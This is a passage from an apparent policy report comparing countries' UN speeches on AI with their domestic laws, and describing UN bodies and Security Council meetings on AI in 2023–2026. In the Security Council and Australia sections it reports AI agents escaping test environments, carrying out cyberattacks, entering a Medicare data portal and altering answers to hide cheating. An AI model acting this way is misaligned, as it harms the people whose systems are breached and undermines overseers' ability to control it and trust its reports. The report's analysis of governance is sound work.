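The table ranks the four countries by how strongly they warned in 2023. It leaves out signatures because all four backed at least one of the summit texts, directly or through the EU.

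| Country | Warning in 2023 | Money for AI safety | Public body | Binding law on AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Israel | Plain, from the prime minister | Hard to find | Directorate to promote AI, 2025 | No general law |
| Canada | "Concerned", from an ambassador | C$50 million, 2024 | Safety institute, 2024 | Bill lapsed, 2025 |
| South Korea | None, but a promise to host a forum | Through the institute | Safety institute, 2024 | AI Basic Act, in force 2026 |
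| Malta | Dismissed the fear | Hard to find | Existing agency enforces the EU's Act | Through the EU |

Ranked roughly from most follow-through to least, the countries are South Korea, Canada, Malta and Israel. Israel gave the strongest warning, which might suggest that leaders warn instead of acting.

Four countries are too few to show that stronger speeches go with weaker policy. If speeches and policy were unrelated, there would still be a nine in 24 chance of an order at least as reversed as this one, on the usual measure of rank correlation. A reader who thinks binding law matters most might put Malta above Canada, which would lower the chance to four in 24. So the result depends partly on how much credit Malta deserves for a law that it shares with 26 other countries.

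The comparison depends on the choice of countries. These four stand out because their speeches differed sharply. If Britain replaced Israel, the strongest warning would come from a country that founded a safety institute within weeks of giving it.

Each country's later policy also has an explanation other than the speech. Israel went to war two weeks after its speech and had already decided against a general AI law. The AI Act covers Malta because Malta is in the EU. South Korea had a bill in parliament before Yoon went to New York, and it later hosted a summit on AI safety. Canada had the AI researchers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio. South Korea and Canada opened their AI safety institutes in the same month, shortly after governments agreed in Seoul to link such bodies, so the summit is a likelier cause than anything said at the General Assembly.

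The forum in Seoul is the only action in the table's period that follows directly from a 2023 UN speech by one of the four leaders. Yoon had promised something specific that his own government could deliver. A specific promise may be a better sign of follow-through than strong language, but it isn't a reliable one, since Trump's promise of an AI verification system for biological weapons was also specific.

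## Brazil and China: calls for UN rules and the laws at home

Brazil and China both want the United Nations to lead on AI rules, and neither was in the smaller group that discussed testing frontier models at Bletchley. President Luiz Inácio Lula da Silva of Brazil has called for international rules in three consecutive General Debates, but the Brazilian Congress has not yet finished an AI law. China has had binding rules on AI since 2022, but its regulators wrote them mainly to control what people read and see. In July 2026 China also founded an AI organisation outside the UN, with Brazil among the members.

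### Lula and the technology companies

Lula did not discuss AI in his 2023 speech, which was mainly about inequality. He came closest when he said that apps and platforms should not abolish labour laws.

A year later, Lula da Silva devoted six sentences to AI in *Speech by President Lula* (2024). He complained of "a true oligopoly of knowledge", in which a few people and companies, based in even fewer countries, control the technology. He wanted AI that reflected the Global South and served peace, and governance in which every state had a seat. Colombia's speaker took up the theme the same day, warning of a global oligarchy, according to Digital Watch's *Digital on Day 1 of UNGA79* (2024). Lula also attacked digital platforms that believe they are above the law, probably meaning X, which Brazil's Supreme Court had blocked that August for defying court orders.

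In 2025 Lula da Silva cut his passage on AI to one sentence, promising in *Luiz Inácio Lula da Silva Speaks at U.N* to help build "multilateral governance" in line with the Global Digital Compact, a UN text on technology that governments had adopted the year before. He then listed measures at home, including a new law to protect children online and bills on digital competition and data centres. He left out the AI bill, although the Senate had passed it nine months earlier.

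Lula was much angrier on 22 September 2026. He said that failing to regulate big technology companies and AI would be "an unforgivable historical omission", according to *World leaders call for stronger AI safeguards at UN General Assembly*. He accused a handful of companies of promoting a race "with no ethical boundaries" and of bypassing the UN and its scientific panel on AI. According to the headline of Brasil de Fato's *Na ONU, Lula critica bets e escala 6×1* (2026), he said that "techno-oligarchs" want neoliberalism without rules.

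These remarks fall mostly under inequality in the categories used for the 2023 speeches. Lula complains about who owns AI and who writes the rules for it, and his mention of a race without ethical limits at most hints that the systems themselves might be dangerous. *Edição 186* (2026) of the newsletter Floresta Digital placed him alongside the twenty or so countries that called that week for human control of frontier AI, but it is unclear whether Brazil signed their declaration.

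UN rules on AI would also need agreement among the same governments that Lula thinks have paralysed the organisation. In the same speech, published in English as *President Lula's full speech at the 81st UN General Assembly* (Lula da Silva and Fox, 2026), he said that the UN's credibility "has never been so low" and blamed a Security Council that does not fulfil its role. He has argued for reforming the UN for years, and would answer that its low credibility is a reason to repair it.

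He has also made the case elsewhere. Brazil hosted the 2025 summit of BRICS, a group of large emerging economies that includes China, India and Russia, and Lula da Silva (2025) counted AI governance among the summit's important decisions in *Discurso do presidente Lula na Cúpula Virtual do BRICS*. At the New Delhi AI summit in February 2026 he said that when a few people control algorithms and digital infrastructure, "it is not innovation but domination", according to LatestLY's *President Lula highlights need for balanced AI governance at India summit*. ANBA's *Brazil's Lula calls for UN-led AI governance* reported that he still wanted the UN at the centre of AI governance but also drew attention to China's plan for a new AI organisation.

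### Brazil's unfinished law

Rodrigo Pacheco, then president of the Senate, introduced Brazil's main AI bill, PL 2338/2023, in May 2023, based on a draft by a commission of legal experts. The Senate passed the bill on 10 December 2024.

The Senate's text sorts AI systems by risk, much as the EU's AI Act does. It would ban some uses, such as social scoring by public authorities, and place duties on companies that use AI for high-risk purposes such as hiring. People could demand an explanation of a decision that affected them and ask for a human to review it. Companies could be fined up to 50 million reais (about $9 million) per violation, or 2% of their Brazilian turnover. Developers of general-purpose models with systemic risk would have to test them and reduce foreseeable dangers. A strict regulator could use that duty to ask about loss of control, but the bill is mostly about people's rights.

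Senators also took social networks' recommendation algorithms off the high-risk list after the opposition objected. The bill was therefore already less strict on the companies Lula criticises at the UN than one would expect from his speeches.

It has been stuck in the Chamber of Deputies since. In June 2026 Hugo Motta, the Chamber's president, put off the vote because deputies were still drafting their version and he wanted an agreement with the Senate first (Lins, *Motta adia votação da regulamentação da IA e aguarda acordo com Senado*, 2026). Agreement matters because if the Chamber changes the bill, it goes back to the Senate, which can restore its own wording. Startupi's *Congresso adia fechamento do Marco Legal e IA habitará no limbo legal* (2026) reported that in July the vote was postponed again, until after the October elections. The bill was still in Congress when Lula spoke in September.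 Congress normally goes into recess shortly before Christmas, so a finished law before 2027 looks unlikely.

Companies already face some AI rules in the meantime. The electoral court, which can regulate campaigns without waiting for Congress, banned deepfakes from election campaigns in 2024, and Startupi described its requirements for the 2026 vote as immediate and severe. Deputies have also advanced smaller bills. In June a Chamber committee approved one that would give consumers a right to human review of automated decisions and require audits for discrimination, according to TeleSíntese's *Comissão aprova PL sobre direitos do consumidor de IA* (2026). In August the same committee backed another that would apply data protection rules to the data AI systems use, according to Gazeta Digital's *Comissão aprova regra sobre uso de dados por inteligência artificial* (2026). Both still need further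 votes.

Brazil has committed little public money to AI safety. Its national AI plan budgets about 23 billion reais for 2024 to 2028, more than half of it for innovation in business. About 103 million reais, less than half of one percent, is for regulation and governance. Some of that might pay for work on AI risks, but a Brazilian budget for testing frontier models is hard to find.

### What China has told the Assembly

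China has sent a different official to the General Debate almost every year. In 2023, Vice-President Han Zheng said that China supported the UN as the "main channel" for creating widely accepted AI rules and standards, on the condition of "full respect for the governance principles and practices of all countries". Under that condition, a country could support UN rules on AI and still censor its chatbots as it chose.

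Wang Yi, the foreign minister, repeated the "main channel" line in 2024 and promoted a Chinese plan to help poorer countries build AI skills and infrastructure. The Assembly had adopted a Chinese resolution on the same theme that summer. Premier Li Qiang spoke in 2025, mostly about trade, peace and the authority of the UN. In 2026 Xi Jinping spoke about AI outside the General Debate, in Shanghai in July and in his talks with Donald Trump in Washington in September.

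China set out its position in more detail in its own documents. Xi announced the Global AI Governance Initiative in Beijing on 18 October 2023, four weeks after Han's speech and two weeks before the Bletchley summit. In it, China opposes "exclusive groups" that obstruct other countries' AI development, an obvious reference to American limits on selling it advanced chips. China also supports discussions within the UN framework about an international institution for AI.

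The initiative also calls on developers to make their systems more explainable and predictable and to ensure that AI "always remains under human control". This is closer to the safety report's concern than anything in Lula's speeches, and it came from a head of state, though not at the UN. China endorsed the Bletchley Declaration soon afterwards.

Chinese leaders usually use a vaguer formula. At the World AI Conference in Shanghai in July 2026, Xi promised to keep AI "safe, reliable and controllable". In Chinese policy documents, the word for "controllable" often appears in a phrase about technology that does not depend on foreign suppliers, and the word for "safe" also means "secure". A listener could take Xi to mean AI that people can switch off, AI that the party can supervise, or AI that runs on Chinese chips. Xi may well want all three.

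Li Qiang presented the Global AI Governance Action Plan at the same conference in July 2025, three days after Trump published the American plan. It covers computing power, data, energy use and help for developing countries, and its safety section proposes risk tests, emergency responses and shared information about threats. It creates no duty for any government or company. Li also proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization that day.

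### The organisation in Shanghai

For a year no country formally announced that it would join. Then 29 countries signed an agreement on 16 July 2026 to establish the organisation, according to *World AI Cooperation Organization founded in Shanghai* (Stan, 2026). The founders include China, Russia, Belarus, Serbia, Cuba, Brazil and Venezuela, along with ten African and twelve Asian countries. The United States, Britain and the EU members are not among them.

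The agreement describes an independent intergovernmental body headquartered in Shanghai. Members commit it to the purposes of the UN Charter and to AI that is "beneficial, safe and fair", according to Xinhua's *29 countries sign agreement on establishing World AI Cooperation Organization* (2026). Xinhua did not mention a budget, an opening date or any powers over AI developers. Only the signed text, the list of founding members and the headquarters location are certain. International organisations normally start work only after enough signatories have ratified, and in Brazil ratification requires a vote of Congress, which has delayed the AI bill.

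This is hard to reconcile with the "main channel". China Economic Review's *China establishes AI governing body with 29 founding nations* (2026), drawing on the Chinese business magazine Caixin, called the new body a push to shape the governance of technology outside the UN system. But António Guterres attended the signing, which he would probably not have done if he saw it as an attack on the UN. He said open-source models were an important way to spread the benefits of AI and praised China's experience with them, according to Caixin's *世界人工智能合作组织在上海成立 29个创始成员国签署协定* (2026).

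So far the organisation looks more like a development programme than a regulator. Xi promised developing countries 5,000 AI training places over five years. These places may be more useful to ministries in Cameroon and Laos, both founding members, than taking part in a debate about superintelligence. But training officials does not reduce the risk that a laboratory in Hangzhou or San Francisco loses control of a model.

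### China's rules at home

China began regulating AI before most countries had introduced a bill on it. Its rules come mainly from the Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator, which also oversees online censorship. The rules are binding, and companies need the regulator's goodwill to stay in business.

| Rules on | In force since | Main duty | Main concern |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recommendation algorithms | March 2022 | Register algorithms that can sway public opinion | Content, unfair treatment of users |
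| "Deep synthesis", such as faked voices and faces | January 2023 | Check users' identities and label the results | Fraud, false news |
| Generative AI services | August 2023 | Pass a security assessment and register before opening to the public | Content, security, personal data |
| Ethics review of research | December 2023 | Get a second expert opinion on listed kinds of project | Harm from research |
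| Labelling of AI-made content | September 2025 | Add a visible label and a hidden one in the file | Fakes |

Registration is the strongest of these rules. A company must show the regulator that a chatbot is safe before offering it to the Chinese public, and by the end of 2024 the regulator had registered 302 services. Under a technical standard published in February 2024, testers put hundreds of questions to the model. It must refuse at least 95% of a sample of questions it should not answer, such as requests for material that undermines the state. It must also answer nearly all of another sample, which includes harmless questions about Chinese politics and culture, so that a company cannot pass by making its model refuse everything.

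A model could do well on both samples and still tend to deceive its developers, because nobody tests for that. The standard advised companies to be cautious about AI that might deceive people, copy itself or modify itself, but gave no test or threshold.

The generative AI rules also exclude models that a company develops but doesn't offer to the public. They would therefore not cover an escape from a test environment like the one by OpenAI's agents in July 2026, and the EU's AI Act probably doesn't either. Hacking another company would still be a crime in China, even if an AI agent did it.

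Among the binding texts, the ethics rules come closest to addressing loss of control. They require a second expert opinion on some projects, including highly autonomous decision-making systems for settings where safety or health is at stake. A committee can stop such a project before anyone builds the system, which the content rules cannot do. But its members would be thinking of systems such as automated controls in a hospital or power station, and the list might not cover general-purpose models.

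Chinese officials openly discuss loss of control over AI in non-binding documents. The AI Safety Governance Framework of September 2024 mentions systems that might acquire resources on their own, replicate themselves and compete with people for control. A second version a year later made preventing loss of control one of its principles. China's counterpart to the foreign AI safety institutes, the China AI Safety and Development Association, links existing universities and laboratories. Its budget is hard to find. The government had planned to send a general AI law to the legislature, but dropped it from the 2025 legislative programme.

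### Whose interests do UN rules serve?

Brazil asks for global rules but has no general AI law, while China has binding rules that mostly address other dangers. Neither country's international proposals would restrict it much. Brazil has no frontier AI company for a UN treaty to restrain. China has several, but neither the action plan nor the new organisation would limit what they may build.

This supports the sceptical view that such calls are really about the United States. Both countries have a quarrel with Washington, and the General Assembly is a good place to pursue it because every member has one vote and the United States has no veto. The American government opened a trade investigation of Brazil in 2025 that included electronic payments, and Lula defended Pix, the Brazilian central bank's free payment system, in the speech in which he attacked the technology companies. He was also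 campaigning for re-election. The speech's best-remembered line, that Brazil does not fit in anybody's backyard, suited the campaign and was aimed at Trump, according to *Lula x Trump* (Pizarro, 2026).

Defenders of Brazil's position reply that it has few other forums in which to influence AI rules. It is not in the G7, was not included in the leaders' session in Seoul, and cannot sign the Council of Europe's treaty without an invitation. According to Floresta Digital, OpenAI has been urging the American government to lead on technical standards for AI and coordinate them with its allies. If that happens, Brazilian companies and ministries will be affected by standards that no Brazilian helped to write. Lula could be right about this even if he also dislikes Trump and wants votes.

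The reply is weaker for China, which endorsed the text at Bletchley, can found an organisation and get 28 other countries to join, and has a direct channel to Washington on AI incidents. China is also one of the two countries whose laboratories matter most, so its domestic rules for them would do more to reduce the risk of loss of control than most measures the UN could adopt.

Brazil can also regulate AI in its own market of more than 200 million people, which defenders of its calls for UN rules tend to forget. The EU regulated American models without waiting for the UN, and Brazil passed its law on children's safety online without waiting either. On the eve of Lula's 2026 speech, Brasil de Fato's *Discurso de Lula na ONU não garante mudanças práticas* (2026) quoted the analyst Ricardo Leães, who played down the speech's importance and thought direct action against American pressure mattered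 more. For AI, Brazil's most direct option is to pass the bill in the Chamber of Deputies.

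## What the United Nations itself built: resolutions, a scientific panel, a Global Dialogue and Security Council meetings

Between 2023 and 2026 the United Nations set up an advisory body on AI, then a scientific panel and a yearly conference called the Global Dialogue on AI Governance. None of them can give orders to governments or companies. The Security Council can, and it held a formal meeting on AI in each of those four years, but it has not used that power to make rules for AI developers.

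### The advisory body and its report

António Guterres told the Security Council in July 2023 that he would convene an advisory body on AI, and he repeated the promise to the General Assembly in September. The body started work that October with 39 experts from governments, companies and universities. One of its two chairs, Carme Artigas, was at the time also representing Spain in leading the final talks on the EU's AI Act.

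The experts published their final report, *Governing AI for Humanity*, in September 2024. Their best argument for working through the UN was their finding that 118 countries took part in none of seven prominent AI initiatives outside it, such as the G7's. Their recommendations included a scientific panel, a regular policy dialogue and a global fund. They considered an international agency with monitoring and enforcement powers, the kind of body Pedro Sánchez had offered to host, but decided against it for the time being. They wrote that governments might need one if the risks became more serious and more concentrated.

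On 22 September 2024, governments adopted the Global Digital Compact, a declaration on technology that included a commitment to create the scientific panel and the Global Dialogue. Agreeing on the details took eleven more months, and the General Assembly set up both bodies on 26 August 2025, according to UNRIC's *The artificial intelligence we want*. Both deal only with civilian AI.

### The resolutions of 2024

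The General Assembly adopted three resolutions on AI in 2024. The United States led the first, adopted in March, on safe and trustworthy systems. China led the second, adopted on 1 July, on helping poorer countries acquire skills, data and computing power. More than 140 countries co-sponsored it, including the United States, and China had co-sponsored the American resolution. The Chinese resolution also endorsed a "non-discriminatory business environment" for AI, an indirect criticism of American limits on selling chips to China.

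Both texts passed without a vote. In the American one, governments acknowledged that badly designed AI could increase the risk of accidents, but neither text describes systems that people cannot stop.

The Netherlands and South Korea drafted the third resolution, on military AI, which the Assembly adopted on 24 December 2024. Russia and North Korea voted against it.

Assembly resolutions of this kind are recommendations, so a government loses little by supporting one. Agreement became harder when the Assembly had to choose the scientific panel's members. In February 2026 it appointed them by 117 votes to 2. The United States, which had led the first resolution under Joe Biden, voted against, as did Paraguay. The US delegate said the panel went beyond what the UN should be doing.

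### The scientific panel

The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI has 40 members who serve for three years in a personal capacity. One co-chair must come from a developed country and one from a developing country, according to Radio Rebelde's *Artificial Intelligence Joins UN Agenda as a Global Governance Priority*. Yoshua Bengio is the co-chair from a developed country. He also chairs the International AI Safety Report, which covers some of the same topics. The panel differs mainly in that the General Assembly chose its members, which gave countries outside the AI summits a say in the selection.

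The members review existing research and write a yearly summary, which must be useful to policymakers without telling them what to do. For example, they can report that AI agents are getting harder to supervise, but they cannot recommend banning them. They presented their first report in Geneva in July 2026. In September they added a short brief on misaligned AI agents, which described the break-out from OpenAI's test environments two months earlier.

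The brief shows that the panel can respond quickly, but it depended on what companies had chosen to publish. *UN Security Council hears AI lab chiefs on loss-of-control risk* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Hugging Face reconstructed the attack from its own records and counted about 17,600 actions by the agents over five days. That is an average of more than two a minute. The panel would have had no power to ask for those records if Hugging Face had kept them private.

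### The Global Dialogue

Governments launched the Dialogue in New York on 25 September 2025. Baerbock (2025), in *Remarks by the President of the General Assembly*, said that member states had agreed that AI was too important to leave to "a privileged few". Ambassadors from El Salvador and Estonia co-chaired the first full session in Geneva in July 2026.

Nearly 4,000 people registered interest in the two-day meeting or attended it, and the organisers received about 1,600 written contributions. If each of the 193 member states had spoken for only three minutes, the speeches would have taken almost ten hours. Delegates did not have to agree to anything, and the Estonian co-chair told them that the aim was to understand their differences better, not to remove them, according to *Setting the Scene*, the United Nations' transcript of the opening.

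Guterres opened the session with three warnings drawn from the panel's report. The first was about speed. He said that AI systems write code and act online with less and less human oversight, and that institutions built to govern machines that follow commands "are not ready for machines that decide". This came closer to warning of a loss of control than most of what he had told the Assembly. The other two warnings were about the concentration of AI in a few companies and countries, and the difficulty of telling truth from convincing lies.

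He then asked for common safety baselines for frontier systems and shared methods of testing them. He also proposed a voluntary child safety pledge for AI companies. Companies that sign would test any system that children can use, prevent it from generating sexual images of children, and make it connect a child in distress to a real person.

Funding is the weakest part of these arrangements. In New Delhi in February 2026, Guterres set a target of $3 billion for a Global Fund for AI, to pay for skills, data and computing power in poorer countries. Spain had offered €3 million at the launch in 2025, roughly a thousandth of that target. In Geneva, Guterres said he would shortly send the Assembly his recommendations on the fund, and that more than 20 countries had nominated training centres for a new UN network.

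| Body | Job | Members | Money | Output by early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Advisory body, 2023–24 | Advise the Secretary-General | 39 experts | Budget hard to find | *Governing AI for Humanity* |
| Scientific panel | Summarise research without prescribing policy | 40 experts | Budget hard to find | First report; brief on AI agents |
| Global Dialogue | Let governments and others compare approaches | All 193 member states, with companies, researchers and campaigners | Budget hard to find; €3 million from Spain at the launch | One full session, in Geneva |
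| Global Fund for AI | Pay for AI skills and equipment in poorer countries | Not yet set up | Target of $3 billion | None |

### Two deadlines for the end of 2026

On 22 September 2025 Maria Ressa, a journalist from the Philippines who won the Nobel Peace Prize, announced a "global call for AI red lines" in a speech during the General Assembly's opening week. More than 200 scientists and politicians had signed it, including ten Nobel laureates. They asked governments to agree by the end of 2026 on what AI must never do, what nobody may use it for, and how to enforce these limits. They named loss of control among the dangers.

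The signatories suggested several limits, including bans on AI systems that copy themselves, AI in nuclear warfare and AI that designs biological weapons, and left the choice open. This made it easier for people with different worries to sign, but it also let a government welcome the call without accepting any particular limit.

With less than a month to go, governments have not agreed on such a list. The main obstacle was clear within two days of the announcement, when Michael Kratsios, Donald Trump's science adviser, told the Security Council, "We totally reject all efforts by international bodies" to control AI centrally, according to Arms Control Association's *UN Addresses the Promise and Perils of AI*. The administration instead wants other countries to adopt American technology, and American standards along with it, according to CSIS's *What the UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance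 Reveals*.

Since 2023, Guterres had also been asking for a narrower limit, binding rules on autonomous weapons, by 2026. In Geneva in July 2026, he was still calling for a ban on them.

### What the Security Council could do

The Security Council has 15 members, five of them permanent. If it finds a threat to international peace, it can impose duties on every UN member, provided that at least nine Council members vote in favour and no permanent member vetoes the decision. It has done this on general subjects as well as on particular wars. In resolution 1373, adopted after the attacks of 11 September 2001, it ordered all countries to make financing terrorism a crime.

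In principle the Council could use the same method for AI, for instance by ordering every country to make developers report any system that escapes from a test environment. Such an order would cover laboratories in countries without an AI law, which neither the panel nor the Dialogue can do. The United States, China, Russia, Britain and France would each have to vote for it or abstain.

The Council's formal meetings on AI have been much more modest. Security Council Report's *September 2025 Monthly Forecast* (2025) lists the first two. Members have also met informally, including for a discussion of AI and hate speech that Albania and the United Arab Emirates organised in December 2023.

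| Date | Presidency | Speakers from outside governments and the UN | Main subject |
|---|---|---|---|
| 18 July 2023 | United Kingdom | Jack Clark of Anthropic; Yi Zeng of the Chinese Academy of Sciences | AI and peace in general |
| 19 December 2024 | United States | Yann LeCun of Meta; Fei-Fei Li of Stanford University | Benefits, misuse and weapons |
| 24 September 2025 | South Korea | Yoshua Bengio; Yejin Choi of Stanford University | Responsible use, including by armed forces |
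| 23 September 2026 | France | Bengio; Sam Altman of OpenAI; Dario Amodei of Anthropic; Clément Delangue of Hugging Face | Safety risks of frontier AI |

### The first three meetings

Loss of control came up at the first meeting, when Yi Zeng told the Council that AI carried a long-term risk of human extinction. Clark said that governments could not leave the development of AI to companies alone. Russia's delegate doubted that the Council was the right place for the subject and wanted experts to discuss it first, perhaps for years.

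Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, gave members nearly the opposite view in December 2024. He said there was no evidence that current forms of AI posed an existential risk. He expected machines to surpass people intellectually over the next decade or two, but said they would "do our bidding and remain under our control", according to the United Nations' *Ministerial-level briefing on artificial intelligence (AI)*. He thought built-in guardrails would shape their behaviour much as laws shape people's. He also asked governments not to hinder open-source models, which Meta was then publishing.

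LeCun's prediction was about machines that did not yet exist, so later events cannot prove it right or wrong. But he also said that current systems could not really reason or plan, and that claim was out of date within two years. The guardrails on OpenAI's agents also failed in July 2026, well before any machine had reached the level he described.

Antony Blinken, the American secretary of state, chaired that meeting and spoke mainly about misuse. He also warned that algorithms built into weapons could malfunction and start a conflict by accident. Speaking about weapons, Guterres said that humanity must never leave its fate to "the black box of an algorithm".

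President Lee Jae Myung of South Korea chaired the third meeting, an open debate in which countries outside the Council could also speak. Guterres, Bengio and Choi were to brief it, according to Security Council Report's *High-Level Open Debate on Artificial Intelligence* (2025). Speaking for his own country, Lee cited Geoffrey Hinton's comparison of AI to a tiger cub that might grow up to kill its owner, according to the United Nations summary. He added that AI might also turn out like the friendly tiger in the animated film *KPop Demon Hunters*. His warning was lighter than Benjamin Netanyahu's in 2023, but it described loss of control, which Lee had left out of his General Assembly speech the day before.

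Lammy, speaking for Britain in *We must ensure AI strengthens peace and security*, told members that superintelligence was "on the horizon". Most other speakers discussed armed forces. Portugal's president, for example, said that people could not delegate responsibility for the use of force to a machine.

The Council adopted no text on AI at any of these meetings. The closest it came was a presidential statement in October 2024 about scientific advances in general. Presidential statements need the agreement of all 15 members. On 31 December 2025, four members (Slovenia, France, Denmark and Greece) issued a joint statement about AI on their own behalf, according to the Stimson Center's *The UN Security Council in the AI Era*.

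### 23 September 2026: the experts and the companies

The 2026 meeting was the first that the Council devoted to the safety risks of increasingly capable AI, including loss of control. France, which held the presidency, called the meeting during the week of the General Debate, when many foreign ministers were in New York. Jean-Noël Barrot, the French foreign minister, chaired it.

According to his text of the speech, *Professor Yoshua Bengio's speech at the UN Security Council*, Bengio said that AI agents had escaped containment, carried out coordinated cyberattacks and altered their answers to hide their cheating. He said that people who suspected AI companies of exaggerating the danger as a marketing stunt were right to be wary, but that independent experts had confirmed the agents' behaviour. He also rejected the companies' explanation that competition forces them to hurry, and said that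 they can slow down.

Bengio wanted governments to license frontier AI as they license medicines, aircraft and nuclear power. A developer would have to convince independent experts that a system was safe before training it, and again before releasing it. He also asked for compulsory liability insurance. Insurers would charge more for dangerous projects, giving developers a financial reason to be careful even where inspectors missed something.

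The company heads agreed that the danger was serious. ABC News reported that Altman said, "We could lose control of the future to AI," and that Amodei said AI could be "a risk to humanity as a whole". Altman also said that laboratories in San Francisco should not make the most important decisions alone, according to Reuters' *AI leaders warn UN of security risks as systems grow more powerful* (2026).

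Their proposals were less demanding than Bengio's, judging by Xinhua's *UN meeting calls for stronger governance, global cooperation on frontier AI* (2026). Altman said companies should not build a system without strong evidence that they could keep it safe. This sounds like the licence Bengio proposed, except that Bengio said who should judge the evidence. Altman also wanted common standards for measuring what models can do, and secure channels for warning governments about new threats.

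Amodei suggested starting with narrow agreements that every country could support, such as a ban on using AI to develop biological weapons. Governments would then need common standards for testing the risks of misuse and loss of control, and ways to assess frontier models and verify each other's promises. The first step is the easiest, because the Biological Weapons Convention already prohibits biological weapons. Verification is harder, since a government that suspected a rival of cheating would want to inspect the rival's laboratories.

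Delangue, whose company had been attacked in July, worried less about powerful AI itself than about its unequal distribution, between attackers and defenders and between a few companies and everybody else. He wanted developers to share full agent traces, the step-by-step records of what an agent did, so that other companies could learn to block similar attacks. He also warned against science-fiction imagery, though Barrot mentioned HAL 9000, the murderous computer in *2001: A Space Odyssey*.

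The proposals also suit the people who made them. Hugging Face makes its money from open models, so Delangue has reason to want more of them, and large laboratories can afford testing standards that might ruin a small competitor. But all four speakers also asked for better reporting of AI incidents, and self-interest doesn't explain that request well, because OpenAI and Anthropic would have the most to report. OpenAI's agents had been involved in another attack in May, and Anthropic had disclosed four cases in which its Claude models reached outside systems during tests, according to Stanciuc.

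### 23 September 2026: the governments

France and Britain accepted the warnings. Barrot said that AI should not advance faster than people's ability to understand, assess and control its risks, and he wanted countries to write common rules within the UN, according to Xinhua. France also had to justify bringing the subject to a body that deals with war and peace. It argued that AI was making dangerous knowledge of cyberattacks, biology and chemistry easier to obtain, the Center on International Cooperation reported. This argument concerns misuse, though the meeting was also about loss of control.

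Ed Miliband, Britain's foreign secretary, said of the company heads' warnings, "We cannot ignore them because they are right." He also repeated Burnham's plan to seek a single set of global standards through the G20.

Kratsios said that worries about control of AI were "not a reason to pause its further development" or to build new global structures. His tone was milder than the year before, when he had said "totally reject", but his position was the same.

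China's ambassador, Fu Cong, repeated his government's position that the UN should be the "main channel" for governing AI. The Irish Times' *Are global controls needed for AI?* (2026) described China as open to international oversight within the UN framework. According to Xinhua, Fu asked governments to improve their regulation and emergency responses for risks from both AI systems themselves and their use. He said that people must always make the final decision on the use of weapons. Much of the speech was aimed at Washington. He objected to exclusive "small circles" that force countries to choose sides, and invited more countries to join China's new AI organisation in Shanghai. The News International's *UN security council hears AI warning from tech leaders* (2026) quoted his warning against "digital hegemony".

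Russia's deputy ambassador took a third position, Xinhua reported. He agreed that people must keep control of AI, but said that each state should decide for itself how to ensure this. He also said that international talks should involve only governments and proceed by consensus. Under those rules, any one government could block an agreement, and companies such as OpenAI could not take part.

Some of the smaller members wanted the Council to act. Lewis Brown, Liberia's ambassador, argued that any technology that affects war and sovereignty is the Council's business, and that the Council should not wait for a disaster. He also warned against regulating too much.

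Reports by Xinhua and the Associated Press mention no resolution or statement from the meeting. One was unlikely, because the meeting was a briefing, at which members listen and give their views, and because both the United States and Russia opposed global rules. Even a brief mention of technology can be hard to agree on. Twelve days earlier, the Council was due to adopt its first presidential statement on terrorism in five years, after reportedly tense talks that were partly about new wording on technology, according to Global Issues' *Security Council LIVE* (2026).

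### The Australian database

On the day of the Council meeting, Australia's prime minister disclosed an intrusion by an OpenAI agent. The agent had entered a data portal for Medicare, the country's public health insurance scheme, according to a headline in iTnews' *AI leaders warn UN of security risks* (2026). Australia said it learned of the intrusion only months afterwards, according to The News International.

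The delay is the most important detail for the Council's debate because a government cannot search for damage, warn the people affected or tell other countries what to look for while an intrusion is secret. Altman asked the Council for fast and accurate incident reports on the same day that one of his company's incidents became known in this way.

Australia appears to have issued no fine, filed no lawsuit and passed no new law in response during the next ten weeks. It already had an AI safety institute, announced in November 2025 with A$29.9 million, and had decided that December to rely on existing laws instead of passing a general AI law. Those laws may fit this case badly. Computer crime statutes usually punish people who intend to break in, and OpenAI's staff presumably did not. Data breach rules generally require whoever holds the data to report a breach, and the holder can't report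 an intrusion it hasn't noticed.

A duty on the developer would deal with this directly. The EU has one for models on its market, but neither the Security Council nor the General Assembly has proposed one for other countries.

### Guterres's framework

On 22 September, the day before the Council met, Guterres gave his last General Debate speech as Secretary-General. *UN chief calls for AI curbs and end to wars* (Slodkowski, 2026) reports that he told the leading AI countries to share information on new safety risks, cooperate on testing and work towards common safeguards. He also asked leaders to create the conditions for "the responsible pacing of AI", which does not call for a pause but suggests that development may be going too fast. He proposed a "multilateral AI risk management framework" with independent oversight.

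He did not say who would provide the oversight or whether it would bind countries. The UN uses "framework" for anything from a list of good practices to the first stage of a treaty, as with climate change in 1992. The obvious starting point would be the testing methods and safety baselines he had asked for in Geneva.

By early December, no draft, timetable or sponsoring government for the idea was easy to find. The Security Council returned to technology on 24 November, in a meeting on how to resolve conflicts in an era of rapid change. Fu told the meeting that AI could help keep the peace or drive escalation (Xinhua, *Humanity should use, govern emerging technologies in responsible manner*, 2026). Governments that wanted firmer commitments were pursuing them elsewhere, through Emmanuel Macron's Paris Call and Andy Burnham's plan for the G20.

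Guterres leaves office on 31 December 2026, and his successor does not have to continue the project. The Secretary-General can propose a framework but needs member states to negotiate and pay for it, and Washington has cut its funding for the UN. The next session of the Global Dialogue, in New York in 2027, will include all the governments whose agreement he would have needed.

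## Whether strong speeches predict policy: the cases compared

In three of the eleven countries, a leader or minister plainly warned that people could lose control of AI. Those three are less likely than the other eight to have a binding AI law, and more likely to have an AI safety institute. With so few countries, either difference could easily be due to chance. A bill already under way in 2023, EU membership and hosting an AI summit explain the results better than the speeches.

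### The eleven countries in one table

A country counts as having named loss of control if a president, prime minister, minister or ambassador said in a speech that AI systems might escape people's control. A general call for human control does not count, because it may be about weapons or ownership. Statements in official documents do not count either.

The money column includes only published sums for AI safety work. For signatures, the table uses the statement that ministers endorsed in Seoul in 2024, because all eleven countries backed at least one summit text and counting any text would not distinguish between them. A safety body is one that tests advanced models or researches their dangers. This excludes Spain's agency, which checks how companies use AI, and Israel's directorate, which promotes AI.

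| Country | Named loss of control | Money for AI safety | Seoul ministers' text | Binding AI law | New safety body |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| United Kingdom | Yes, 2023 and 2026 | £100 million | Yes | No | Yes, 2023 |
| Israel | Yes, 2023 | Hard to find | Yes | No | No |
| South Korea | Yes, 2025 | Hard to find | Yes | Yes, passed 2024 | Yes, 2024 |
| United States | No | $10 million | Yes | No federal law | Yes, 2023 |
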